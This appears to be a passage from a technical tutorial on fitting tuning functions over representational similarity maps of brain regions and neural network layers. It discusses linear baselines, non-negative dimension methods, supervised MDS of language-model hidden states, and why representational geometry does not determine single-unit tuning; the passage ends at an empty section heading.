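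In the within-region version, each voxel's map comes from its own region. The variance explained was significantly above zero in four of the 12 regions: V1, LO-2, TO-1 and PHC-2. The paper's abstract describes success in higher-level but not early regions, which is hard to reconcile with the result for V1, an early region. The fitted hills narrowed from the back of the brain to the front, so voxels further forward responded to more specific parts of their map.

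The scores were low, at under 8 per cent of the variance, but a single presentation in a scanner is very noisy, and the scores were often around half of the noise ceiling. Bergey and colleagues measured that ceiling as the correlation between the training and test responses, which is on the same scale as a share of variance. The voxel in the earlier example had a ceiling of 75 per cent, and two single measurements of it would also correlate at 0.75. When the training response is an average of two presentations, it contains less noise and the correlation rises to 0.80. The reported ceiling is therefore slightly too high, and the model may have done a little better than the comparison suggests. Even so, much of the predictable variation did not fit a single hill on a flat map.

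In the between-region version, a different region supplies the map. For each target region, the researchers chose the source region that best fitted the training responses, then scored its predictions on the test responses. Picking the best of eleven maps by test score would have inflated that score. Scores for this version were significantly above zero in every region except V3, hV4, LO-1 and LO-2, and the researchers attribute its better performance to the free choice of source. In a master's thesis on the same model, *Modelization of human visual system neural organization*, Bergey (2025) found that TO-1 supplied the best map for most of the later regions.

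Supplementary tables for a 2026 preprint on the model give a different count. The within-region version is significant in the same four regions as before, but the between-region version is now significant in all 12, though only barely in V3 and LO-1 (p = 0.049 in each). With the best source region, the average variance explained ranges from 0.8 per cent in V3 to 5.9 per cent in PHC-2. In the four regions that were not significant before, it is about 1 per cent (V3, hV4 and LO-1) or 2 per cent (LO-2), so these new results add little to the case for the model. The tables also qualify the claim that a map from another region works better. The between-region version is significantly better in six regions, significantly worse in V3 and LO-2, and not clearly different in the other four.

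Gaussian curves can fit some voxels closely when researchers know the relevant stimulus property in advance. *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* fitted Gaussians to voxel responses over numerical size and kept only voxels for which the curve explained more than 50 per cent of the variance. It averaged each voxel's responses across all participants, which removes much of the noise, so that figure isn't directly comparable with 8 per cent.

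### What changes for a network

All work under the name "representational tuning model" uses brain scans. No one is known to have applied the model to the units of an artificial network, although someone may have fitted an equivalent one under another name. How well it describes network units is therefore unknown, and finding out would require several changes to the test used for voxels.

The most important change is to test the model on whole stimuli that were left out when building the map and fitting the hills. The researcher then places these stimuli on the finished map with the projection formula used for the motorcycle. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) notes that simulations based on network activations contain no measurement noise and do not vary from trial to trial. The same is true of the activations themselves, so Bergey and colleagues' test would give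 a perfect score even to an absurd model with a separate narrow spike on every photograph.

This is also a harder test than predicting a second response to the same photographs. Because a network unit's responses contain no noise, a score of 8 per cent would mean that the model misses 92 per cent of the real variation in them.

Statistical significance also becomes less informative. With ten thousand noise-free stimuli, a score of a fraction of a per cent can be reliably above zero. A model that always predicts the mean scores zero, and a useful description of a unit should beat a stronger baseline than that.

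Soto and Ashby point out that an ordinary encoding model, such as a Gaussian over a known stimulus dimension, can predict responses to the chosen stimuli before the researcher collects any data. A model over a similarity space built from activations can't do this, whether the activations come from a brain or a network. To place a new photograph in a network's similarity space, the researcher has to run it through the network, which also reveals the response of the unit being modeled. The prediction is still useful because it shows how far the other units' responses determine this one, but only if the unit itself is left out of the space.

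### When a unit predicts itself

In the original example, unit A's response is 4 to animals and 0 to vehicles. The map's horizontal axis places animals at x = −2 and vehicles at x = 2, so the tuning function 2 − x fits unit A perfectly. But the fit is circular, because the horizontal axis comes from unit A's responses alone.

If we rebuild the map without unit A, only unit B still varies, so the map shrinks to a line with the dog and the bicycle at one end and the horse and the lorry at the other. Each end has one animal and one vehicle, so the best prediction for unit A is now 2 everywhere, and its score drops from 100 per cent to zero.

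Testing on new stimuli doesn't prevent self-prediction, because the unit's own response also helps determine where each new stimulus falls on the map. Suppose ten units have equal variance and unrelated responses. A two-dimensional map keeps two of the ten independent directions, so a linear fit over it explains a fifth of each unit's variance on average, even for new stimuli. With a thousand such units, the figure is 0.2 per cent. Self-prediction is therefore a minor problem in a large layer of units with similar variance, but a serious one in a small layer or for a unit whose variance is large enough to dominate an axis.

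The remedy is to leave each unit out of its own map. This is easy with Euclidean distances, because a squared distance is a sum over units and the researcher can subtract the unit's contribution. For example, the squared distance between the dog and the lorry falls from 20 to 4 without unit A. Rebuilding the map for every unit in a large layer would be slow. It is quicker to divide the units into ten groups and fit each group's units over a map built from the other nine groups. A unit may still score well because another unit responds almost identically, which shows that the layer carries the same information twice.

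The map can also come from another layer, which is the network equivalent of the between-region version. In the brain study, a voxel outside the source region can't have helped build the map. According to the 2026 tables, between-region scores were significantly lower than within-region scores in only two of 12 regions, so self-prediction probably contributed little to the within-region results.

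A similar circularity arises when the stimuli that most activate a unit define the axes. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, researchers made a separate two-dimensional map for each neuron in V4, an intermediate visual area. They positioned about 200,000 computer-rendered images on each map by their similarity to the image that activated the neuron least and to the one that activated it most. They then measured how well a linear function of the two coordinates explained the neuron's predicted activity. Some relationship is likely because the two reference images come from the extremes of the neuron's responses, so the researchers ran controls in which they replaced one or both kinds of reference image with random images.

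### The linear baseline

A flat, tilted surface is a simpler alternative to the hill:

r(x, y) = b + w₁x + w₂y

When the unit belongs to the layer that supplied a Euclidean map, the researcher can work out how well this plane will fit without running a regression. Let u be the unit's responses after subtracting their mean. The axes of the map are √λₖvₖ, where the vₖ are eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other. Because of the link between MDS and PCA, the unit's responses are a weighted sum of these axes:

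u = w₁√λ₁v₁ + w₂√λ₂v₂ + w₃√λ₃v₃ + …

Since the eigenvectors are at right angles, the sum of the squared responses is λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂² + λ₃w₃² and so on. Regression on the first K axes recovers the first K weights exactly and leaves all the other terms as error. The variance explained is therefore

R² = (λ₁w₁² + … + λ_K w_K²) / (λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂² + λ₃w₃² + …)

A plane fitted over the map explains the share of a unit's variance that lies along the axes the map keeps. This follows from how MDS works, so it applies to any unit in any network, trained or untrained. The average of this share over all units, weighted by their variance, equals the map's share of the total variation. If a two-dimensional map accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in a layer, planes will explain 10 per cent of its units' variance on average. The equality is exact for the stimuli used to build the map and approximate for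 new ones. With correlation distances, it applies to the response patterns after centring and scaling, not to the raw responses.

A researcher who fits Gaussians to a layer and reports an average score of 12 per cent may have discovered very little, because the Gaussian contributes only the amount by which its score exceeds that of a fitted plane.

The Gaussian can fit better than the plane only if the map omits some axes, because the plane already fits perfectly when every axis is included. The Gaussian can then make use of a curved relationship between the remaining axes and the missing ones. For example, suppose the researcher keeps only the first axis of the horseshoe of four objects in order of size, which puts the objects at −0.85, −0.35, 0.35 and 0.85, and fits a unit in the next layer that responds only to the two middle sizes. A straight line explains none of this unit's variance,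 because the response rises and then falls by the same amount. A Gaussian centred on zero, with a suitable gain and offset, explains all of it.

The comparison has to use held-out stimuli, because the Gaussian will always fit the training data at least about as well as the plane. If its centre is very far away and its width is very large, the Gaussian is almost a plane across the map. With the right gain and offset, it can then approximate any plane as closely as needed.

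A plane can also approximate a Gaussian over a limited range. The unit centred on the lorry is Gaussian by construction, but the best-fitting plane for its four responses, 0.456 + 0.174x + 0.112y, explains 95 per cent of their variance. For the motorcycle, the plane predicts 0.80 and the Gaussian predicts 0.88. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs stimuli all around the proposed peak, including some on the far side, where the Gaussian falls but the plane keeps rising.

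### Hills and ramps

A sigmoid is an S-shaped ramp that rises in one direction across the map and levels off at both ends. It describes a unit that prefers a direction, such as "more vehicle-like", while a Gaussian describes a unit that prefers a location. The choice between them affects how a researcher would describe the unit, and research on faces shows how difficult that choice can be.

Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, used a map of faces from a statistical model of facial shape and texture, with the average face at the origin. A face's direction from the origin corresponds to the person's identity, and its distance corresponds to how distinctive the face is. They showed ten people in a scanner 12 faces each, at three distances in four directions, with every face seen from two viewpoints. Each person saw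 a different set of faces with the same arrangement, so that the results would not depend on particular faces.

Carlin and Kriegeskorte compared three accounts of how neurons might respond. In the first, each neuron's response follows a sigmoid ramp that points in a random direction across the map. In the second, each response is a Gaussian hill, with the centres scattered around the average face. The third ignores the map and applies edge-like filters to the pictures. They simulated a population of neurons under each account instead of fitting individual voxels. They then computed the distances between the 24 stimuli and used a grid search to find the parameters whose distances best matched the measured ones. Finally, they tested each model on a participant and a set of faces that they had left out of the fitting.

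In the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, the ramps and the filters both reached the lower bound of the noise ceiling, and the Gaussian hills performed comparably. People's judgements of how similar the faces looked did not separate the models either, but the region's average activity did. Measured activity increased with distance from the average face, as the ramps and the filters predicted. The Gaussian model predicted a decrease, because most of its hills cluster around the average face. A version with more hills far from the average face matched the distances considerably worse.

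A researcher can run the same check on a network by adding up the fitted functions of all the units in a layer and comparing the total with the layer's actual total response to each left-out stimulus. Network units don't need the extra step that the face study's successful models generally required, which mixed each simulated neuron's response with the population average to imitate the pooling in a voxel.

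There is also a reason to expect ramps in networks. In many of them, a unit multiplies the outputs of the preceding layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rising function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Over a complete Euclidean map of the preceding layer, the weighted sum is a plane. The unit's tuning is therefore a ramp, with a flat floor where the function cuts it off, and it can't be a hill. Hills can still appear over a map that leaves out axes or comes from a different layer. This makes the ramp with a floor a natural candidate to test alongside the others:

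| Function on a two-dimensional map | Parameters | Unit it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 3 | responds steadily more in one direction |
| Ramp with a floor at zero | 3 | is silent up to a boundary, then responds steadily more |
| Sigmoid | 5 | responds more in one direction, between two limits |
| Gaussian | 5 | responds most at one location |

The shape of the map can hint at which tuning function to try. *Ramp-shaped neural tuning supports graded population-level representation of the object-to-scene continuum* simulates voxels that respond to images ranging from single objects to whole scenes. When the simulated voxels had ramp-shaped tuning, the images formed a perfectly straight line. Narrow Gaussian tuning produced a geometry with many more dimensions. A strongly curved arrangement along a single known gradient is therefore a reason to try the Gaussian, although it doesn't show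 that any particular unit has hill-shaped tuning.

For some units, none of these functions will fit well. For example, a unit might respond to the dog and the lorry, which are at opposite corners of the map, but not to the horse or the bicycle. The best plane explains none of this unit's variance, and no circular Gaussian can explain more than a third, because a single peak can't cover both corners without also covering at least one of the others. The fitted centre might be at the lorry, in which case a researcher who looked only at the centre would miss the unit's response to the dog.

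Describing a unit by its weights on several dimensions avoids this restriction. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* takes this approach to four people's scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The researchers derived a set of dimensions from the voxel responses and then measured how far each voxel's tuning concentrated on a few of them. For a voxel with weights x₁ to xₙ, the index is

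s = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

With four dimensions, a voxel with weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 scores 1, one with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 0.59, and one with equal weights on all four scores 0. A researcher could compute the same index for network units to find those for which a single centre and width would be misleading.

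## Choosing axes that carry a meaning

A unit's fitted centre is a set of coordinates, and these mean nothing until the axes do. Classical MDS doesn't ensure this, because rotating the whole map leaves every distance unchanged. Here are the four stimuli before and after a clockwise turn of 45 degrees:

| | Original position | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (−2, −1) | (−2.12, 0.71) |
| horse | (−2, 1) | (−0.71, 2.12) |
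| bicycle | (2, −1) | (0.71, −2.12) |
| lorry | (2, 1) | (2.12, −0.71) |

The dog and the horse are still 2 apart, and the dog and the bicycle are still 4 apart. A unit centred on the lorry has the same width and makes the same predictions as before. But the first coordinate of its centre used to show that the unit prefers vehicles, and now it mixes being a vehicle with being large.

MDS returns one orientation, with the direction of greatest variation as its first axis, but that axis need not match any property a person would name.

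A simple remedy is to keep the map and draw named directions on it. If the researcher knows each object's weight, regressing weight on the two coordinates gives an arrow that points towards heavier objects. This requires measurements of each property to be drawn. Other methods make the axes themselves meaningful, either by restricting the values the coordinates can take or by starting from labels.

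### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Psychologists sometimes show people three objects and ask which is least like the other two. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) applied this task to an image network. The researchers computed each choice from the network's activations. They took the inner product of each pair of activation patterns, found the pair with the largest product, and treated the remaining image as the odd one out.

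In the small activation matrix, the inner product is 23 for the dog and the horse, 5 for the dog and the bicycle, and 7 for the horse and the bicycle, so the bicycle is the odd one out. The rule doesn't always agree with the distances in the RDM, because an inner product increases with shared activity but has no direct penalty for differences. Among the dog, the bicycle and the lorry, for example, the lorry's inner product is 7 with each of the others, although it is much closer to the bicycle.

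The next step is to give each image a short list of weights, one per dimension, that predicts the choices. If wᵢ is the list for image i, the probability that i and j stay together in a triplet with k is

P = exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ·wₖ) + exp(wⱼ·wₖ)]

This formula alone doesn't determine the axes, because rotation preserves inner products as well as distances. Mahner and colleagues therefore required every weight to be zero or positive and assumed sparsity, meaning that most weights are close to zero.

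Suppose the dog and the horse have weights (1, 0), and the bicycle and the lorry have weights (0, 1). Any slight rotation would make one of these weights negative, which the non-negativity constraint forbids, so the researcher can only swap the two columns. The zeros prevent rotation here, but if the only weights were (0.87, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.87), the researcher could rotate them by up to 30 degrees either way without producing a negative number. Sparsity then favours an orientation that puts objects on the axes, such as one that turns (0.87, 0.5) into (1, 0).

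These restrictions also increase the number of dimensions. An MDS axis can have animals at −2 and vehicles at 2, but a non-negative dimension has only one meaningful end, so animals and vehicles each need their own dimension.

Mahner and colleagues recorded the 4,096 units just before the output of VGG-16, an older image classifier. They used 24,102 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and sampled 20 million triplets. For comparison, they fitted the same model to 4.7 million human choices about the same kinds of object. Each fit began with 150 dimensions and dropped those that applied to too few objects. Because the fit starts from random weights, they ran it 32 times. They matched dimensions between runs using half of the objects, measured the agreement on the other half, and kept the most reproducible run.

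The analysis produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's dimensions captured 84 per cent of the variance in similarity between images. The human dimensions captured 83 per cent, which was 91 per cent of the variance that could be explained given the noise in people's choices.

### Naming the dimensions and checking the names

To name the network's dimensions, Mahner and colleagues asked 12 people to give each one up to five labels. For each dimension, participants saw a grid of images ranging from those with the highest weights to those around the 32nd percentile. Two raters also classified every dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from the network.

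Most human dimensions were semantic, while visual and mixed dimensions were more prominent in the network. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was smaller but still present in CLIP, which learns to match images with text. The raters could not classify five of the 68 human dimensions and six of the network's 70.

The researchers then tested whether the names were right. To score new images, they trained a linear model to predict each dimension from the network's activations. The model explained at least 75 per cent of the variance in every dimension. They made heat maps of the image regions that raised a dimension's score, generated artificial images to maximise it, and edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black. The results mostly agreed with the names.

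Comparing the network's dimensions directly with the human ones gave weaker support for their names. The network dimension closest to the human "animal" dimension had very low weights for some pictures of animals and high weights for cages and mesh. A "string" dimension included objects that were not string-like. The earlier checks missed this because they mainly show that the named property can raise a dimension's score, so a dimension can pass them while also responding to something else. A better test of a name is to look for stimuli that have the property but score low, or that lack it but score high.

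Overall similarity scores also do not show these differences. The two systems' similarity tables correlated at 0.55, and the best-matched pair of dimensions at 0.80. Removing dimensions one at a time showed that the network's computed choices sometimes matched people's but depended on different dimensions.

Researchers can also put the odd-one-out question to a language model in words. Dimensions fitted to its answers describe the model's behaviour, not the activations of any particular layer. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024) reports stable 66-dimensional embeddings for a language model and for a multimodal model that also takes images. The embeddings grouped objects by meaning, many of their dimensions were interpretable, and they aligned well with activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces. The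 paper concludes that the models' object representations have much in common with people's but are not identical. The closeness of 66, 68 and 70 means little, because the number of surviving dimensions depends partly on how strongly the method favours sparsity and when it drops a dimension.

### Factorising similarities or activations directly

Triplets make it possible to treat people and networks alike. For a network alone they are a detour, because the researcher already has every inner product and can factorise a table of similarities instead. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, did this for 162 image models. They converted the distance between each pair of patterns z into a similarity between 0 and 1, and looked for a table W of non-negative weights that reproduces the similarities:

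Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²), with W chosen to minimise ‖S − WWᵀ‖²

They fitted 50 dimensions per model and treated the solution as unique except for the order of the columns. But separate runs on the same model had a typical agreement of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

The study then measured how often each dimension recurred in other models, and asked online participants to label 1,059 representative dimensions. Participants labelled 78 per cent of the dimensions that recurred least as neither visual nor semantic, compared with 4 per cent of those that recurred most. But how often a dimension recurred was almost unrelated to how much it contributed to its own model's similarities (a correlation of 0.08). A researcher who keeps only the dimensions that people can name may therefore discard a large part of the geometry.

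The widely shared dimensions also don't match human judgement closely. They predicted 42 per cent of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37 per cent for the less shared half and 33 per cent for guessing. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports a noise ceiling of 66.67 per cent for this task and a model trained on human choices that reached 61.7 per cent.

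Factorising the activation matrix itself gives a more direct description of the units. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, used the model

D ≈ RW

where D is the activation matrix, R gives each component's response to each image, and W gives each unit's weight on each component. Both R and W must be non-negative, and the method assumes that small values are more likely than large ones. Unlike the components from PCA, these depend on the units' own axes, so they change if someone rotates the units themselves. The researchers used 20 components, repeated the fit 50 times and discarded components that didn't recur. They reported similar results with 10 to 30 components.

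They applied this to brain scans of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset and to several image networks. To name each brain component, they looked at the images with the highest and lowest responses and proposed a property. To measure how well the name fit, they asked online raters how prominent that property was in each of 1,000 images and correlated the ratings with the component's responses. The correlation was 0.80 for "faces" in the ventral stream, the visual pathway associated with recognising objects, but only 0.30 for "scenes" in the lateral stream, which is associated with motion and social information. Squaring these correlations shows that "faces" accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in its component's response and "scenes" for only about 9 per cent, so "scenes" describes a tendency at best.

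Marvi and colleagues described the networks' components by inspecting images. Trained networks had components for faces, scenes, words and various animals, while untrained networks seemed to respond to low-level features. In both cases, visual similarity appeared to dominate.

A sum of non-negative parts can't reproduce negative numbers, which are common in the hidden states of language models. Converting distances to similarities, as the 2026 study did, avoids this problem but loses the direct link to individual units. Mahner and colleagues also warn that their method can't recover features in superposition, where a network stores many features in overlapping patterns across the same units.

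### Starting from labels

Some stimuli have a natural numerical label, such as a calendar date. If every prompt mentions a date, a researcher may want to know whether the hidden states form a circle, with December next to January. Plain MDS would show the circle only if the date were one of the main sources of variation, and in realistic prompts names and actions may account for more of the variation. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which the researcher specifies a shape, such as a circle, and then looks for it in the hidden states.

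Supervised MDS starts with a formula for the ideal distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between any two labels. It then looks for a linear map W from hidden states x to a space with few dimensions, where the distances should match the ideal ones. The objective is to minimise

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs. Since this is slow to solve, the researchers used an approximation. Classical MDS turns the ideal distances into a target position for each prompt, and a regression with a small penalty on large weights predicts those positions from the hidden states. The second step is an ordinary linear probe, a simple model that reads a property from activations, except that MDS supplies its targets.

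The distance formula defines the shape. With labels y usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|, the seven candidates were:

| Shape | Ideal distance |
|---|---|
| Line | δ |
| Logarithmic line | \|log yᵢ − log yⱼ\| |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(π\|log yᵢ − log yⱼ\|/2) |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) |
| Discrete circle | min(δ, M + 1 − δ), where M is the largest label |
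| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, 1 otherwise |

For dates, 1 January is 0, early July is about 0.5 and 31 December is 1. The two ends of the year are as far apart as possible on the line, but they coincide on the circle, where early July is opposite them at a distance of 2.

Tiblias and colleagues compute the score on prompts left out of the fit. They sum the squared differences between the projected and ideal distances, then divide by the sum of the squared ideal distances. They call this ratio the stress, S, and report −log S, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0 means the squared errors add up to as much as the squared ideal distances, and 2.3 means they add up to about a tenth as much.

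Each prompt stated what three people did and when, and ended with a question or an unfinished sentence whose answer was one of their names. The time was a date, a time of day, a duration, a frequency or a famous twentieth-century event. Three variants kept the dates or times but asked about the season, warm and cold months, or the part of the day. The models were versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with two to three billion parameters, and versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion.

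In the small Llama model, dates scored 2.27 on a circle, 2.15 on a semicircle, 1.85 on a line and 0.46 as clusters. When the prompt was about the season, the same dates formed clusters instead, so a map describes the hidden states only under a particular question. Durations and frequencies fitted a logarithmic line best, although the researchers caution that their labels were also spaced logarithmically. For cities, a sphere scored between 2.14 and 2.29 in three models, while a flat map and two other shapes scored between 1.77 and 2.12.

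### When the map finds the shape it was given

A linear regression with more inputs than training examples can map those examples to almost any positions, including a circle in the wrong order. The small models' hidden states have between 2,048 and 3,072 dimensions, and the researchers used at most 500 prompts per task, so only the score on held-out prompts counts.

As a further control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and fitted the best shape again. These are the results for the small Llama model:

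| Label | Best shape | Score, real labels | Score, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Circle | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Season | Clusters | 5.51 | 1.00 |
| Warm or cold month | Clusters | 6.05 | 0.38 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| Famous event | Semicircle | 1.97 | 0.72 |
| Frequency | Logarithmic line | 3.41 | 0.52 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Part of the day | Clusters | 5.67 | 0.96 |

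The date score is lower here than the 2.27 above because the researchers split the data differently. Shuffled labels don't score zero, and their score varies with the shape, so each shape needs its own control. The time-of-day task shows why these controls matter. The circle beat the other six candidates but barely beat shuffled labels, and in Qwen the gap was only 0.07. The researchers acknowledge that they found no well-organised shape for this task at the end of the prompt, although they found a clear circle at the token for the time itself.

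The shuffled control shows that the hidden states contain information about the label, but not that they are arranged in the proposed shape. Suppose a layer has 12 units, one for each month, and each unit responds only to its own month. The months are all equally far apart, so the layer contains no circle. But a linear map can send the January unit to one o'clock, the February unit to two o'clock and so on, and new prompts about the same months will land on the circle too. Another linear map could put them on a line just as well. Shuffling the labels would ruin both fits, so both would pass the control.

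Some of the published scores similarly fail to distinguish the shapes. For warm and cold months, six of the seven shapes had identical scores, because two groups of points fit all six. In most other tasks, ordinary cross-validation could not separate the best shape from the next one to three. Tiblias and colleagues then drew 500 random resamples of the data, and the best shape scored significantly higher than the others in every task except warm and cold months. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because resampling adds no new prompts, and with enough resamples even a tiny consistent gap becomes significant.

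The researchers suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once, but the flexibility of the linear map could also explain the close scores. One way to tell is to average the hidden states for each month and compare the distances between the averages in the full layer, before applying any supervised map. If December is closer to January than to June, the layer itself has at least some of the circular structure; if not, the circle comes from the map. Testing whether the model uses that structure requires interventions on the activations.

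### Which method to use

Plain MDS is enough when a researcher needs only distances, for example to find groups of stimuli or to predict a unit's responses with a circular Gaussian, since rotation doesn't change these results. Plain MDS is also the best place to start with an unfamiliar layer, because it can reveal a shape nobody thought to propose. The researcher can add arrows for known properties afterwards.

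Non-negative dimensions are more useful when the stimuli are varied and the aim is to describe units in words. If the units have no negative outputs, factorising the activations gives each unit's weights directly. Triplets are worth the extra work when comparing a model with people, or when a model's answers are available but its activations are not. Dozens of dimensions are too many for a single Gaussian, because its centre would need a coordinate on each one. Reporting a unit's weights is more practical, as is choosing two or three dimensions before looking at the unit and fitting the Gaussian over those. Researchers should name the dimensions using one set of stimuli and collect ratings of how well the names fit using another.

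Supervised MDS suits stimuli with a reliable label and only a few plausible shapes. On a circle of dates, for example, a unit's centre can be read as a date such as early March. However, the map may cover only a small share of the layer's variation, so a researcher should report that share alongside the stress. A unit that fits poorly over a map of dates may be responding to the names instead.

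## Choosing the unit to fit, and why geometry does not settle tuning

A researcher with a map and a tuning function still has to decide what to count as a unit. Many different sets of neurons can produce the same RDM, and in some layers a single neuron, though the obvious candidate, is no more natural a unit than any other weighted sum of the activations.

### From tuning to geometry

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain in their review *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that tuning determines geometry, but not the reverse. A full set of tuning functions gives every unit's response to every stimulus, and the distances between stimuli can be calculated from those responses.

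Gaussian tuning makes this calculation short. Suppose a layer has a great many units with the same width σ, and their centres are spread evenly over a map. If two stimuli are a distance d apart on that map, the squared distance between their response patterns is proportional to

1 − exp(−d²/4σ²)

The table shows the resulting distance between patterns as a share of the largest possible one:

| Distance on the map | Narrow tuning (σ = 1) | Wide tuning (σ = 4) |
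|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With narrow tuning, two stimuli at a distance of 4 evoke responses about as different as any two stimuli can. Kriegeskorte and Wei call this a "splitter" code, since it separates similar stimuli almost as strongly as dissimilar ones. Wide tuning gives a "lumper" code, in which similar stimuli stay close together. The distance between responses levels off under narrow tuning, which also bends a single gradient into a horseshoe.

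### From geometry back to tuning

The reverse inference fails. Take a layer with two units, where unit 1 reports each stimulus's first coordinate on the map of the dog, horse, bicycle and lorry, and unit 2 reports the second. Another network has a layer with units 3 and 4, whose responses are

u₃ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and u₄ = (u₂ − u₁)/√2

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −2 | −1 | −2.12 | 0.71 |
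| horse | −2 | 1 | −0.71 | 2.12 |
| bicycle | 2 | −1 | 0.71 | −2.12 |
| lorry | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |

These are the same numbers as in the previous section, where the 45-degree turn was only a choice about how to draw one network's map, but here the two layers actually respond differently.

Their distances are nevertheless identical. For example, the squared distance between the dog and the lorry is 16 + 4 = 20 in the first layer and 18 + 2 = 20 in the second. The same holds for any rotation of any number of units. If u and v are two response patterns and Q is a rotation matrix, then QQᵀ = I, and

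‖uQ − vQ‖² = (u − v)QQᵀ(u − v)ᵀ = ‖u − v‖²

Both layers therefore have the same RDM and the same MDS map, and they would match perfectly under RSA. But unit 1 responds to vehicles of either size, and unit 2 to large things of either kind. In each of units 3 and 4, the difference between animals and vehicles accounts for 80 per cent of the variance and size for 20 per cent. A researcher might still call them a lorry unit and a horse unit, because unit 3 responds most to the lorry and unit 4 most to the horse.

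Kriegeskorte and Wei demonstrate the same thing with a population of bell-shaped tuning curves for edge orientation. After a rotation, each new curve is a weighted sum of the old ones. A weighted sum of planes is another plane, so rotating a layer doesn't change the share of its total variance that planes explain. But a weighted sum of Gaussians usually has several peaks and dips, so a single Gaussian fits it badly.

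Anyone fitting Gaussians to a layer can therefore run an easy control by multiplying the activation matrix by a random rotation matrix and fitting the rotated units too. The rotation doesn't change the map. If Gaussians fit the original neurons much better than the rotated units, the neurons' tuning has a structure that the geometry can't reveal. If they fit both equally well, there is little reason to describe the layer neuron by neuron.

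### What "the layer encodes size" can mean

A weighted sum of units recovers size perfectly from either layer. The sum is unit 2 alone in the first layer and (u₃ + u₄)/√2 in the second. If "the layer encodes size" means that a linear readout could recover size, the claim is true of both layers, and the geometry is enough to establish it. If it means that some units are devoted to size, the claim is true only of the first layer, and no RDM or map can show this.

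The difference matters when a unit is deleted. Deleting unit 2 makes the dog and the horse indistinguishable but preserves the distinction between animals and vehicles. Deleting unit 4 leaves unit 3, which still responds differently to each of the four stimuli. Neither reading of the claim implies that later layers use size.

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) identify conditions under which the ambiguity disappears. They study idealised networks that encode the required information while keeping activity and weights as small as possible, and whose units can't have negative outputs. Requiring non-negative outputs rules out many rotations, as requiring non-negative dimensions does. If the tuning curves are "different enough", every optimal solution contains the same single-unit responses.

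Their result uses the dot products between patterns, which contain more information than distances. Adding 3 to every response of units 3 and 4 makes those responses positive and changes the dot products, but not the distances. A researcher with only an RDM therefore can't use the requirement that outputs be positive to rule out the rotated layer. A trained network may also fall short of the optimum that the proof assumes.

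### When a neuron is a natural unit

Whether a neuron is special depends on what the network does with its output. If the next step only multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, rotating the activations by Q and applying Qᵀ just before the weights leaves the output unchanged. Nothing in this computation favours the original neurons over the rotated ones.

An elementwise nonlinearity, a function that the network applies to each unit separately, removes this freedom. The most common example replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the pattern (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the original pattern by 45 degrees clockwise first gives (0, −1.41), which the function turns into (0, 0). Later weights can't make up for the rotation because the function has erased the rotated pattern. A neuron's output just after such a function is therefore a sensible default unit, though this doesn't guarantee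 that the neuron has a single meaning.

Fitting a convolutional channel also requires choosing a position. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has more than 1.5 million units, but most of them apply the same filter at different places in the image. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *‘Artiphysiology’ reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, therefore studied tuning using only the central position of each convolutional channel and all the units in the later layers, 22,096 in total. A single position is the more precise choice for a tuning function, unless the question is whether a feature appears anywhere in the image.

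A single dimension of a language model's hidden state is usually a weaker choice. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the hidden state at each token is a running total that each layer takes as input through weight matrices and then adds to. Apart from details such as the normalisation between layers, this design allows the rotation described above, so it gives no individual dimension a special role. Training may still favour some dimensions, since common training algorithms adjust each weight separately. The neurons with an elementwise nonlinearity inside each layer are better candidates.

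A direction is a weighted sum of units, such as the one that recovers size from units 3 and 4. It suits layers with arbitrary dimensions, but the researcher has to justify the weights. They might come from a regression on a known property, or from the difference between the average patterns for two groups of stimuli. The researcher then needs to test the tuning function on stimuli that weren't used to choose the weights. A good fit for a direction taken from the map is not evidence of tuning, because a plane fits a Euclidean map's own axes perfectly.

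### Comparing layers one unit at a time

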